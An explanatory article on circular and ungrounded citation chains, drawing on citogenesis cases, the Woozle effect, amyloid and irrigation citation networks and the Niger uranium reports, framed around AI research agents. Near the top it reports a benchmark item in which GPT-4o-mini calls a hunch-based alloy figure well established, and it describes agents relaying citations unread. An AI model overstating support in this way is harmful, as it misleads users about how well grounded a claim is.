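# Detecting circular and ungrounded citation chains in AI research agents

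## What is a circular or ungrounded citation chain?

A citation chain is the series of documents a reader follows to trace a claim to its origin: the document that states the claim, the source it cites, the source cited there, and so on. The chain is grounded if it reaches a primary source, the document that produced the data or first-hand record behind the claim, such as a survey report or a laboratory measurement. It is ungrounded if it reaches no primary source, and circular if it returns to a document already in the chain. Ungrounded and circular chains occur in medicine, hydrology and encyclopedias. They now also matter for AI research agents, which are language-model systems that plan searches, read sources and write cited reports, because an agent can cite a real and relevant source for every sentence and still pass on a guess as fact.

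*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), a test of how language models treat repeated claims, includes an example about the melting point of an invented alloy, Karneth bronze. Four web pages (an encyclopedia, an alloy reference site, a trade news site and a materials fact sheet) give 924 °C as a settled figure, and all four cite the same blog. Its author, a hobbyist with a garage furnace, never got a clean thermometer reading and admits that the number is a hunch. An answer citing the four pages would pass an ordinary inspection, because the links open and the pages are on the subject and contain the number. GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's older and smaller models, called the figure well established, saying that multiple sources document it.

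To produce such an answer, a research agent turns the user's question into a plan and a set of search queries, runs the searches, reads some of the results, condenses them into notes, and writes the report from the notes. Often several models share the work, and the model that writes the report may see only another model's summary of the sources. Evaluators usually check the report by opening each cited page and judging whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that pass this check. The check catches invented and irrelevant references, but it covers only the link between the report and the cited page. It doesn't establish whether that page reports an original measurement or repeats a number from another source, so an answer about Karneth bronze could have perfect citation recall even if no one had ever measured the metal's temperature.

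### The claim network

Tracing a claim further back requires a map of who cites whom for that claim. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) drew such a map for the belief that β amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in patients with inclusion body myositis. An ordinary citation network links two papers whenever one cites the other, but Greenberg kept only the citations that bore on this belief and called the result a claim-specific citation network, or claim network for short. Its nodes are documents, and an arrow runs from each document to every source it cites for the claim. The same paper can therefore be well grounded in one claim network and badly grounded in another.

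The origin of a citation chain is the document where tracing ends, whether or not it contains any data. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) sorts the end points of two citation networks about irrigation into four kinds, which also apply to other subjects. Some end points contained original data, some made the claim with neither data nor a citation, some did not contain the claim at all, and the researchers could not obtain the rest. A network with many end points gives the impression that many people established the figure independently, but only reading the end points shows how many did.

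*Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications* (Leung, Kuhn and Dumontier, 2022) traces the claim that 300 to 400 physicians in the United States die by suicide each year. One article from 2019 gives 300 and cites two sources. The first is the website of a suicide-prevention foundation, but the cited version does not contain the figure. The second is a 2017 literature review, which gives 400 and cites a page on the medical news site Medscape. That page gives 300 to 400 and cites nothing. The paper records 49 statements of the claim, and every chain ends in a statement with no source, a page that does not contain the claim, or a page that the researchers could not check.

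A document is grounded for a claim if it is a primary source for that claim, or if it states the claim and cites at least one document that is itself grounded for it. The test has to start from primary sources and work outward to the documents that cite them. Otherwise, two pages that cite only each other could each count as grounded because the other does.

### The Lake Orn example

This invented example shows all the common faults. Somebody adds the claim "Lake Orn is 212 metres deep" to an encyclopedia entry, E, without a source. A newspaper article, N, takes the figure from E without crediting it. A book, B, cites N, and a review article, R, cites both B and N. A travel guide, T, also gives 212 metres and cites a geology paper, G, which discusses the rocks around the lake but doesn't contain the figure. Later, an editor notices that the claim in E has no source and adds a citation to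 N. A depth survey, S, has measured 187 metres, but nobody cites it.

These are the arrows that a reader, or an agent, can see:

```
R → B → N
R → N
E → N     (added in a later edit)
T → G     (G does not contain the figure)

S         (measured 187 metres; no arrows)
```

The picture shows no loop because the newspaper (N) never cited E, its source for the figure. Adding the missing arrow from N to E gives the path E → N → E, and the figure has no support outside that loop. Without the arrow, all three lines of citation end at N, so a trusting reader might assume that the figure originated there, perhaps from a reporter's interview with a surveyor. A program that searched the visible citations for loops would find none.

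The loop is one of four defects in the example, and they call for different remedies. Following a looping chain further turns up no new sources, so the claim can be grounded only through a branch that leads out of the loop. If there is such a branch, the loop does little harm. For example, if E had also cited a real survey containing the figure, the claim would still be grounded and E's citation of N would be redundant.

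R's defect is that its sources share an origin. It cites two works, which a reader will naturally count as two pieces of support, but B took the number from N. Two sources are independent for a claim only when neither derives from the other and they share no origin. Repetition that makes one source look like several independent ones is called circular reporting, even when there is no actual circle. Sources that share an origin can still be well grounded. If ten textbooks all take a depth from one careful survey, all ten are grounded, but they still amount to one measurement.

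The travel guide's citation leads to what Greenberg calls a dead end, a document cited for a claim that it does not contain. The guide's writer must have found 212 metres somewhere, possibly in E, but no citation records it. Puy and colleagues found a real example in a 2014 United Nations water report, which at least six documents cite for a figure that isn't in it. A research agent that reads T and copies its reference to G without opening G has made a relayed citation, and its own report repeats the dead end.

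The remaining case is the first version of E, an origin that states the claim without data. The Karneth bronze blog is another such origin, though the blogger admits to guessing. The encyclopedia's contributor may have guessed, misremembered, or copied the number correctly from a chart, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

Checking each link on its own catches very little of this. Four of the five visible arrows lead to a document that contains the figure of 212 metres, so only T → G fails the check.

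The four defects differ from fabricated references, which name documents that do not exist. Fabricated references are a serious problem in machine-written text, but a catalogue search exposes them, and every document in the Lake Orn example would pass that search. A defect in the sourcing also does not make a claim false. If the survey had measured 212 metres instead of 187, the encyclopedia's figure would be correct, but the citations would be the same and the figure would still be ungrounded. The claim that irrigation takes 70% of the world's freshwater withdrawals is a similar case. Most citation paths for it lead to no data, yet it lies within the range of 45 to 90% that Puy and colleagues calculated from the available models and datasets. Greenberg likewise examined belief in the amyloid claim and ran no experiments on whether it was true. A broken chain removes a reason for confidence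 in a claim, but finding out whether the lake is 212 metres deep still requires someone to check S or measure the lake.

### Why loops are rare among papers and easy on the web

The loop at Lake Orn depends on an editable encyclopedia. Such a loop could hardly occur among dated, finished publications. If every document cites only earlier ones, a loop A → B → C → A would require A to be older than itself. Mathematicians call a network without such loops a directed acyclic graph, and *StatCite* (2026), a dataset of citations in statistics and data science, treats its paper network as one for this reason. A printed paper's reference list is also fixed. *Citing for High Impact* (2010) notes that a scholarly citation network gains nodes and arrows over time but loses none.

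Real citation data contain a few loops and a few citations that point the wrong way in time. *Time and Citation Networks* (2015), which draws on physics papers and US patents among other data, reports that under 1% of citations point the wrong way. *Order in Innovation* (2023) reports about two loops per thousand citations across eight networks of documents related to vaccines, and notes that the dates attached to a clinical trial or a patent can span several years. Papers in the same journal issue also sometimes cite each other, and *CitNetExplorer* (2014), a program for mapping citation networks, deletes the citations that cause these loops. *Order in Innovation* likewise removes a citation from every loop. This makes a network easier to map but hides possible circular sourcing, so anyone looking for it should start from the raw data. Even in the raw data, two papers that cite each other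 may not form a loop in any claim network, because each may cite the other for something different.

Web pages escape the rule because one address can hold many versions. The encyclopedia entry is older than the newspaper article when N copies it and newer when it cites N, and a map with a single node for E bends these two moments into a circle. Give each version its own node and the circle straightens out:

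```
E (edited) → N ⇢ E (first version) → nothing
```

The broken arrow represents copying that no citation records. When its steps are put in chronological order, the circular chain is an ungrounded chain that ends in an unsourced sentence, so a page's revision history can be more useful for tracing a claim than its current text. Jiao and colleagues collected six real cases of this pattern, known as citogenesis, in which a Wikipedia article came to cite publications that had repeated its own unsourced statement.

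A page may also change after it is cited, which makes the citation harder to check. In the physician network, one version of the Medscape page presents a loss of as many as 400 physicians a year as a reliable estimate, while another version at the same address states that an accurate estimate is impossible. (The paper by Leung and colleagues gives inconsistent years for the cautious wording.) Articles cited the suicide-prevention foundation's site six times between 2011 and 2018, but Leung and colleagues could retrieve only the 2018 version, which lacked the figure. They could not determine whether the site had never included the figure or someone had removed it after it was cited.

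### Two meanings of "citation laundering"

A weak claim can come to look respectable by passing through more reputable or more numerous documents, much as money is laundered. Papers published in 2026 use the term "citation laundering" in at least two ways, and the difference affects what a checker has to do.

Jiao and colleagues use "laundering" to describe several sources hiding one weak origin. The blogger's hunch about Karneth bronze is treated as established fact because four pages repeat it. The same thing happens in the Lake Orn example when R, a review article, cites both B and N for a claim that came from one stray sentence in the encyclopedia. Greenberg's term "amplification" is broader and refers to the spread of a claim through documents that cite it but add no data.

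In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term when a single link cites a real and relevant passage for a claim stronger than the passage supports. In one of their examples, the source says that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the answer citing it drops the "may". In another, the source says an Ebola patient typically infects around 1.5 to 2.0 people, and the answer says 2.0. Their annotators had instructions to judge only whether the passage supported the stronger statement, not whether it was true. When such strengthening turns a hedged or hypothetical claim into a firm fact by citation alone, Greenberg called it transmutation, and a long chain offers many chances for it. The Lake Orn figure would also be an example if the newspaper had written "perhaps 212 metres" and the book "212 metres".

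A careful reader can catch the kind of citation laundering that Wang and colleagues describe by comparing the sentence with the cited passage. That comparison doesn't expose the kind in Jiao and colleagues' test, because every cited passage there fully supports the sentence and the weakness is earlier in the citation chain. From here on, "citation laundering" without a qualifier means one weak origin hidden behind several sources.

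## How do false claims acquire real sources?

In Randall Munroe's 2011 xkcd comic *Citogenesis*, a false claim gains a source much as the depth of Lake Orn did. A Wikipedia user writes that Steven Chu, then the US energy secretary, designed the scroll lock key in a college project. A rushed journalist looks Chu up on Wikipedia and calls him the key's creator in a news story. Surprised readers flag the Wikipedia sentence for review, and an editor finds the news story and cites it. Other writers then repeat the claim because it now has a real source.

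Nobody after the first user has to be dishonest. The journalist is careless, but the readers who flag the sentence and the editor who finds a citation are following Wikipedia's guidelines. But every step removes evidence that a later reader would need.

When the user saves the sentence, the reason for it is already missing, as it was at Lake Orn. The writer may now even be a language model. The lack of a footnote is still a useful clue, as is the page's revision history, which records when the sentence was added and from which account.

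Newspapers rarely give sources for background details, so a news story that repeats an unsourced statement from Wikipedia usually has no link back to it and no "citation needed" tag. Once an editor cites the story in the Wikipedia article, the statement looks sourced, and only the page's edit history shows that it predates the story. New writers may then cite the newspaper without ever looking at Wikipedia, so a correction there won't reach them.

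After the comic appeared, editors changed the real Wikipedia entries on Chu and the scroll lock key to match it, according to *978*, explain xkcd's page of notes on the strip.

### Four Wikipedia cases

The Casio F-91W, a digital watch, came out in June 1989. In March 2009 a Wikipedia editor entered the year as 1991, perhaps by mistake. In April 2011 the BBC ran a feature on the watch that also gave 1991, probably taken from Wikipedia. First-hand sources repeatedly confirmed 1989 to people who asked, but the wrong year stayed on Wikipedia because its editors normally count the BBC as reliable and a private reply is not a published source. Nobody had published evidence for 1989 that editors could weigh against the BBC feature until June 2019, when Phillip Moyer of KSNV, a television station in Las Vegas, published an article about the error. Editors could cite his article, so they restored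 1989.

Dylan Breves was a New York City student aged seventeen when, in July 2008, he changed Wikipedia's entry on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". He cited no source. The name was a private joke, because he and his brother had mistaken coatis for aardvarks on a trip to Iguaçu Falls in Brazil. About a year later, he searched for the phrase and found that hundreds of websites had repeated it.

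On 21 June 2010 the *Independent*, the *Daily Express*, *Metro* and the *Daily Telegraph* all used the name in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. The stories very likely drew on a single study or press release, even though four national newspapers look like ample support for a nickname. They came out on the same day, and the *Express* and *Metro* both counted ten of the animals in Cumbria. A book from the University of Chicago Press used the name in 2013, and a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book used it in 2014. The chapter uses the name to introduce a passage from Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, so a reader might well think the name was as old as the passage.

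Wikipedia's entry cited one of the newspaper articles for the name. Eric Randall found no use of the phrase online before Breves's edit and told the story in the *New Yorker* in May 2014, and editors removed the phrase from the entry.

The toaster hoax began on 6 February 2012, when a lecturer at the University of Surrey warned a class not to use Wikipedia as a source and mentioned a friend who had edited the toaster entry to take credit for the invention. Afterwards a student called Alex replaced the friend's name with that of another student, Alan MacMasters, who had supposedly invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. (Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting*, published in August 2022, puts the prank in 2011.) A year later Alex wrote a biography of MacMasters, with a photograph of Alex doctored to look Victorian. Alex and other editors kept adding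 to it.

The *Scotsman* and the *Mirror* repeated the story, as did museums, government bodies and books in several languages. A Scottish primary school devoted a day to MacMasters. When the Bank of England asked the public whom to put on the £50 note, MacMasters was among the 989 eligible names it listed from 227,299 nominations. Part of the loop was deliberate, since Alex and others cited the published accounts to support the Wikipedia text.

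In July 2022 Adam, a teenage student in Kent whose teacher had talked about MacMasters in class, looked the inventor up and noticed that someone had edited the photograph. He posted about the edit on Reddit but did not suspect the rest of the biography. A reader raised the post on Wikipediocracy, a website for critics of Wikipedia, where users worked out that MacMasters the inventor had never existed. Wikipedia's editors deleted the biography and blocked Alex's account.

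Removing a claim from Wikipedia may come too late to stop it from acquiring a source, as the word "fluffle" shows. In 2007 an editor wrote in the entry on rabbits that people in parts of northern Canada often call a group of them a fluffle. Another editor removed the sentence in 2010, but it returned in 2015 with a source dated 2011. That source is four years newer than the claim, and its writer could have picked up the word from the entry or a copy of it. In June 2023 the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit.

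An invented word is also harder to correct than a wrong date, because the word becomes real once people use it. Books have used "a fluffle of rabbits" since the 2010s, so an encyclopedia could truthfully report it as a recent coinage. The claim that the expression is customary in Canada still has no support.

### The Niger uranium reports

Intelligence services can also give false claims real sources, and they have more reason than encyclopedia editors to hide their sources from one another. In October 2001 SISMI, then Italy's military intelligence service, passed the CIA a report that Iraq was trying to buy yellowcake, a uranium powder, from Niger. The report was based on forged documents. SISMI's head, Nicolò Pollari, wrote that the source was reliable but that it was not possible to assess the information's quality. By September 2002 the US Defense Intelligence Agency was stating without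 qualification that Iraq had been trying to buy yellowcake.

The material kept arriving by new routes. SISMI supplied it again that September. French intelligence had warned both SISMI and the CIA in July that the papers were fakes. Rocco Martino, a former Italian agent, was offering them around, and in October the Italian magazine *Panorama* gave a set to the American embassy in Rome. An American intelligence official later described the affair to the *Los Angeles Times* as "the same bad information coming in different doors". In his January 2003 State of the Union speech, President George W. Bush credited the claim about African uranium to the British government, which made it sound like an ally's separate discovery.

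People had checked the story in Niger long before the speech. In February 2002 an American general met Niger's president, the US ambassador made inquiries, and the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador with contacts there. All of them found the sale very unlikely. According to a later Senate report, nobody passed Wilson's findings up to the CIA's director, so the allegation spread more widely than the findings against it. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, compared the documents with real correspondence from Niger's government. Its experts reportedly recognised them as forgeries within hours, because the dates and the names of officials were wrong.

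It is still disputed whether Britain's claim had the same origin. The Butler review, a British government inquiry, called it well-founded, on the grounds that several other sources supported it and that the government did not have the forged papers when it made its assessment. But the IAEA stated in May 2004 that member states had given it no information that appeared to be based on anything except those papers. An outsider can't settle this by tracing citations, because the chain runs through secret reports.

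### The Woozle effect

In 1979, two decades before Wikipedia existed, Beverly Houghton spoke of a related fault, the "Woozle effect", on a conference panel about research on the abuse of women. The name comes from A. A. Milne's *Winnie-the-Pooh*, in which Pooh and Piglet follow what they think are a Woozle's tracks through the snow and find more and more of them. Christopher Robin then explains that they have been walking in circles, following their own footprints.

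Richard Gelles, a sociologist of family violence, described the mechanism the next year. One investigator reports a finding with its limits attached, a second cites the finding without the limits, and others then cite both as though the result held generally. Gelles's example was his own 1974 study, which had a small sample and which later writers presented as if it had a large one. (Some researchers have since credited Gelles with coining the term.)

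Unlike the Wikipedia claims, a Woozle may originate in a real study. In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reporting from medical records that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Other writers later cited it as evidence about patients taking opioid painkillers at home, whom it did not cover. A 2017 letter in the same journal counted 608 citations of the original, with a marked rise after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market. In a case like this, somebody has to find the original source and also read it to check which patients it covered.

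### How people found the origin

In the Wikipedia cases, the revision history supplied the most useful fact, the date the claim first appeared. The history can't show whether the editor made the claim up or copied it from a source without citing it.

Comparing that date with the date of the cited source gives a stronger hint, and a program can do it as well as a person. In 2014 an anonymous editor wrote on Wikipedia that the British comedian Dave Gorman had taken a career break for a sponsored hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. When somebody questioned this, the supporting citation was an article in the *Northern Echo*, a regional newspaper, published that September, after the edit. The editor therefore couldn't have found the story in that article. The dates don't show whether the reporter took the story from Wikipedia or heard it independently, perhaps from Gorman himself. Gorman settled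 the question in 2016 when he denied on his television show that the trip had happened.

Asking someone with direct knowledge is usually the quickest way to a firm answer, but the witness must not have got the story from the person asking. Alex Haley, who wrote *Roots* (1976), grew up with a family tradition about an ancestor called Kunta Kinte who was kidnapped near the Gambia River. Haley told the story to a group of Gambian experts, who looked for a griot, a traditional oral historian, who might confirm it. In the village of Juffure, a man named Kebba Fofana told Haley a very similar story. After the book came out, researchers found that Fofana was not a true griot and had retold what Haley told the experts.

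Much of the case against the Brazilian aardvark relied on the lack of any record of the name before 2008. The strength of such evidence depends on what records one would expect to find. A common English name for a well-known animal should appear somewhere in print or online before then. A word used only in speech in one region might not, so finding no "fluffle" before 2007 is weaker evidence by itself, although a custom that is "often" observed should have left some record.

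The toaster and uranium hoaxes were easier to expose than the other claims because each included a fabricated exhibit. Adam could see that the photograph was wrong without knowing anything about toasters, and the IAEA could compare the letters with real ones. A bare sentence, such as the wrong year for the watch, gives an investigator nothing to examine.

### Wikipedia's rules and its record of incidents

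Wikipedia's policy on verifiability tells editors not to cite Wikipedia articles, websites that mirror them, or publications that rely on Wikipedia for their material. This forbids citogenesis, but editors can apply the rule about publications only when the reliance is visible, and a journalist who takes a date from Wikipedia seldom mentions it. The policy would have ruled out the BBC's article on the watch as a source for 1991 if anyone could have proved that the year came from Wikipedia. Editors only suspected it, and they had to weigh that suspicion against the BBC's general reputation, which is a fair guide to its reporting but weak evidence for an incidental date in a feature.

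Wikipedia editors keep a public record of the cases they discover, the *List of citogenesis incidents*. On its discussion page, one contributor asks for a clearer line between real citogenesis and cases where reputable outlets only repeat a false claim from Wikipedia. If a newspaper copies an error and Wikipedia doesn't cite the newspaper, deleting the sentence from Wikipedia at least corrects the encyclopedia. Once Wikipedia cites the newspaper for the claim, an editor who deletes the sentence has to argue against a published source. A separate list of hoaxes preserves a copy of the MacMasters biography. Real incidents can also be used to test language models, and Jiao and colleagues collected their six incidents for this purpose.

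These lists can't show how common citogenesis is, because they include a case only after someone has exposed it. Input calls the true prevalence "practically impossible to know". Exposure often depends on luck or a confession. Andreas Kopietz, a journalist, admitted inventing a nickname for a Berlin street that the media later repeated, and the aardvark story includes details that only Breves could supply. Pranksters remember what they did and may enjoy telling it, but someone who mistypes a year has nothing to confess, so the lists probably greatly underrepresent honest mistakes like the one about the watch.

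Routine clean-up adds a further bias because it removes the most obvious false claims. Annie Rauwerda, who wrote the *Input* article and often patrols recent edits, reports that most vandalism is obvious, and an IBM study in 2003 found that editors usually repaired it very quickly. The false statements that survive are therefore the plausible ones, and many of those are too dull for anyone to question. The known cases also don't show how long a false claim typically lasts. Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal god, stayed on Wikipedia for about ten years until a volunteer caught it in 2015, but claims that are still undetected have no end date, so they can't be included in an average.

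To estimate a rate, researchers have to choose a set of claims or documents first and then trace every one. Weiner and Hala did this for estimates of the number of human trafficking victims in a 2008 study for the Vera Institute of Justice in New York. They searched the literature from 1990 to 2006 and found 114 estimates in 45 publications. Only one of the 45 publications cited original research.

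## How much of a claim's citation network rests on data?

Weiner and Hala checked only what each publication cited directly for its number of trafficking victims. Tracing a claim further back requires building its whole citation network, following every chain to its end and counting how many reach data. Greenberg did this for the amyloid claim, and Puy and colleagues did it for two figures about irrigation. Hardly any of the documents cited for the irrigation figures contained data. The amyloid chains did lead to laboratory results, but mostly to the same four papers, and authors almost never cited the papers with contrary results.

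### The amyloid network

Greenberg searched PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical papers, for articles in English that might link muscle disease with β amyloid, with the larger protein it comes from, or with that protein's RNA. The search found 766 papers, of which 242 discussed these molecules in inclusion body myositis. Greenberg copied out each statement about the claim with its references, which gave 675 citations, and noted which papers contained experimental data on the question. A second investigator checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with data. Of the citations, 636 supported the claim, 21 were critical and 18 were neutral.

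Greenberg also counted citation paths. A path is any unbroken run of arrows from one document to another, so the visible Lake Orn network has six paths, made up of its five single arrows and R → B → N. The amyloid network had 220,553 paths supporting the claim. Counts can get this large because paths multiply quickly. If one new website cited R for the depth of Lake Orn, it would add four paths: one to R, one through R to B, and two to N. Between 1996 and 2007, the supportive amyloid citations increased sevenfold and the supportive paths 777-fold, and most of the difference comes from this kind of multiplication.

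Ten of the papers reported experiments on whether the molecules are abnormally present in patients' muscle. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers.

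Greenberg calls this citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain it, because two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones. One of those two reported contrary results that its own authors never cited, though they cited other data papers about β amyloid 104 times.

To measure the effect of this neglect, Greenberg scored each paper's authority from the pattern of citations, much as a search engine ranks web pages by their links. All ten of the top-scoring papers supported the claim. He then simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time, and five of the six neglected papers became authorities too. This indicates that the apparent consensus depended on authors omitting critical findings, though it doesn't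 show whether the claim is true.

Amplification in this network ran through a few review articles. One review lay on 63% of all citation paths, compared with 2% for other papers chosen at random, and four reviews by a single research group together lay on 95%. No review article mentioned the critical data, so an author who relied on reviews might never have learned that it existed. Citing a review is still often reasonable. *The power of citation*, a 2026 editorial in a biology journal, notes that a discovery may have too many contributors to credit in one sentence. It recommends citing a good review alongside a careful selection of primary papers, advice that works only if the review is balanced.

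Greenberg calls a further group of faults invention, in which citation itself creates a fact. One example is the narrower claim that β amyloid builds up before the muscle shows other damage. Early papers proposed this as a hypothesis, and later papers cited them for it as a fact. Nine of the 37 citations for this claim led to papers that contained nothing about the order of events. Seven papers also cited abstracts as if they were full articles, which made results without published methods or data look peer reviewed.

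A few distorted citations can affect a large part of a network. One of the six critical papers reported neither β amyloid nor its parent protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation of the claim. Within ten years, those three citations had led to 7,848 supportive citation paths.

Citation bias or invention also appeared in eight of nine grant proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Greenberg had requested 27 and received the nine that seemed most relevant to the claim, so they aren't a random sample.

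### Two figures about irrigation

Puy and colleagues examined the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of its freshwater withdrawals. Authors usually cite these figures in the opening lines of an article to show why the subject matters, and rarely dispute them. One widely used land model also takes the 70% figure as an input, and the World Bank cites it to argue that irrigation will have to give up water to industry and households.

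The researchers searched Dimensions, a database that indexes the full text of many publications, for the key words of each claim within 25 words of one another. They then checked the texts of the results for the figures, either with a program or by reading. The food claim appeared in 616 of its 3,090 search results, and the water claim in 2,548 of its 3,734. When a document cited a source for the figure, the researchers added that source and checked it in the same way. The final networks had about 765 documents for food and 2,925 for water, the oldest from 1966.

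The researchers labeled each document by hand. A document that made the claim was "modeling" if it derived the figure from data, "citation backup" if it cited another source, and "no citation" if it did neither. A document that didn't make the claim was a dead end, labeled "no claim", and one that the researchers couldn't obtain was "NA". They also recorded whether each document stated the figure as a fact, an approximation, an upper or lower limit, or part of a range.

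About 30% of the documents in each network were end points, but only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the figures provided original data. In the food network, 40% of citation paths ended at a dead end and another 40% at a document with neither data nor a citation, so 80% had no support. In the water network, each share was 30%, so 60% of paths had no support.

More than 1.5% of the paths do reach data, because a few well-known databases attract many citations. A further 11% of paths ended in documents that the researchers couldn't obtain. Subtracting those and the unsupported paths leaves roughly 9% for food and 29% for water. The 1.5% figure has itself already changed in the retelling. The University of Birmingham's *Widely cited stat on global water and food security ‘hearsay’*, an announcement of the study, gives it as the share of documents *citing* the statistics that contain data,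 whereas the researchers counted documents *cited* for them. (The paper isn't entirely consistent either, and in one passage applies the 1.5% to the end points.)

The most cited source for both figures is Aquastat, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's database. A chain that reaches Aquastat counts as grounded, but the database gives the food figure little support. Its series on irrigated grain has covered 47 countries since 1995, none of them in Europe or the Americas, and almost all the values are estimates carried forward unchanged. Its water data support the 70% figure better. The unweighted average across countries is far from 70%, but an average that gives more weight to the heaviest users comes close, and a weighted average suits a claim about the world's total.

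The oldest source with data for the food claim is a 1974 Russian book by L'vovich, who forecast that irrigated land would have to supply 40% of *grain* by 2000. Only one document in the network cites the book, so the forecast probably did little to spread the present-tense claim about all crops.

Transmutation, in which a hedged statement becomes a flat one when cited, affected 9% of the paths in both networks. In one case, the source gives a range of 40 to 45% of the world's food, and the document citing it gives 40%. In about 8% of paths, a flat statement became a hedged one.

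Several authors kept the number but changed what it measured, turning 70% of water *withdrawals* into 70% of water *consumption*. Some of the water that farmers withdraw returns to rivers and other water systems, where others can use it, but consumed water is no longer available. The altered figure therefore describes a much more serious shortage.

### Counting documents and counting paths

The formulas behind these percentages don't quite match the description of the results, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to build a similar measure into a research agent. Puy and colleagues call a document terminal if it cites nothing for the claim, so that its out-degree, the number of arrows leaving it, is zero. With V for the set of all documents in the network, the unsupported terminal documents are:

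```
V_no_claim    = { v in V : out-degree(v) = 0 and label(v) = "no claim" }
V_no_citation = { v in V : out-degree(v) = 0 and label(v) = "no citation" }
```

A predecessor of a terminal document is any document from which a path leads to it. Equation 6 in the paper divides the number of predecessors by the number of documents:

```
P_no_claim    = (number of predecessors of V_no_claim)    / (number of documents in V)
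P_no_citation = (number of predecessors of V_no_citation) / (number of documents in V)
```

The text presents the results as shares of citation *paths*, but this formula gives shares of *documents*. Lake Orn shows how much the two can differ. Its visible network has six documents: the encyclopedia entry (E), the newspaper (N), the book (B), the review (R), the travel guide (T) and the geology paper (G). It excludes the depth survey because nobody cites it. N, which has no citation, and G, which doesn't contain the claim, are terminal. Five of the six paths reach a terminal document, and R → B stops before reaching one.

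| What is counted | Lead to N (no citation) | Lead to G (no claim) | Lead to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, out of 6 | 3 (B, R, E), or 50% | 1 (T), or 17% | 0 |
| Paths that reach an end, out of 5 | 4, or 80% | 1, or 20% | 0 |

The whole network is unsupported when measured by paths, but only 67% is unsupported when measured by documents, because two of the six documents, N and G, have no outgoing arrows.

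Adding the two document shares can also count a document twice. If R cited G as well as B and N, it would be a predecessor of both terminal documents, and the formula would give 3/6 for N and 2/6 for G. These shares add up to 83%, although only four of the six documents (67%) cite anything.

The published 80% for food can't be a simple share of documents. If about 30% of the documents are end points, at most about 70% can lead to one. Either the 80% is a share of paths, as the paper states, or some documents are counted both as end points and as leading to one. The code and data are public, so readers can check.

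A similar mismatch affects the amplification index, which measures how much a single document adds to the unsupported spread of a claim. In the text, the index of a document v is the number of paths that start at v, are longer than one arrow and don't end in a document with data. Equation 8 is broader. With M for the set of documents labelled "modeling", it reads:

```
AI(v) = number of paths from v for which
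        length > 1   or   the last document is not in M
```

Because of the "or", the equation leaves out only direct citations of data, which is also the rule in the supplement to Greenberg's paper. Unlike the verbal definition, the equation counts a single-step citation of an unsourced newspaper and a path that reaches data through a review. At Lake Orn, the index of R is 1 by the verbal definition (R → B → N) and 3 by the equation (R → B, R → N and R → B → N). The index of B, which relies entirely on the newspaper, is 0 by the verbal definition and 1 by the equation.

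An alternative to both versions is to count the paths that end without data, which gives two for R and one for B. This count is easier to interpret, but it still doesn't discount sources that share an origin.

Puy and colleagues report an average index of 1.3 for food and 1.8 for water, but a few documents scored far higher. The highest in the food network scored 14, and six of its seven direct citations were dead ends. In the water network, one document supported the 70% figure with 23 citations, eight of them to dead ends, and started 39 paths that didn't lead to data. A long list of references can therefore add very little support to a claim.

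### Claims that do reach data

A claim's citations can lead directly to real experiments and still give a misleading picture of the evidence. The amyloid network suggests this, and *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018) examines a case that is easier to interpret because the set of experiments was small and stayed the same for years. Between 1965 and 1968, four randomised trials tested whether a diet with less fat, or different fat, helped people who had already had a heart attack. The Oslo trial was reported as favourable to the treatment, and the other three were reported as evidence against it. No further trial of this kind reported full results before December 1984, when a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health endorsed dietary treatment.

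Leng collected 62 reviews from 1969 to 1984 that discussed at least one of the trials. Of the 28 that read the trial evidence as favourable, 23 cited only the Oslo trial, and just one cited all four. To compare groups of reviews, Leng divided the number of citations they made to the trials by the number they could have made:

```
D = E / (number of reviews × number of trials)
```

The 28 favourable reviews made 37 of a possible 112 citations to the four trials, so D was 0.33. D was 0.56 for the 17 unfavourable reviews and 0.68 for the 17 that reached no clear conclusion. The inconclusive reviews therefore used the largest share of the evidence, and their conclusion agrees with recent meta-analyses of the trials.

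Every favourable review cited a primary source directly. If those citations were the whole network, the amplification index of each review would be zero by either definition, and a program that checked only for grounding would approve them all. To detect the problem, it would have to search for trials that the reviews did not cite. Leng couldn't establish whether the reviewers chose evidence to suit their opinions or formed their opinions from the only trial they knew. Preference for one's own side can't fully explain the citations, because three of the unfavourable reviews also cited only the Oslo trial.

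Authors may not have read what they cite. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (Treasure, 2014) discusses 51 follow-up studies of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Fourteen of them cited a 1944 lecture on progress in chest surgery, which contains a single case report and, in Treasure's view, is irrelevant to the operation. Nothing in the lecture's title suggests the case, so a literature search wouldn't have found it, and Treasure concludes that authors must have taken the reference from one another. The only study with a comparison group, which questioned the benefit of the operation, received two citations. Treasure is a surgeon and a long-standing critic of the operation, but the citation counts don't depend on that opinion.

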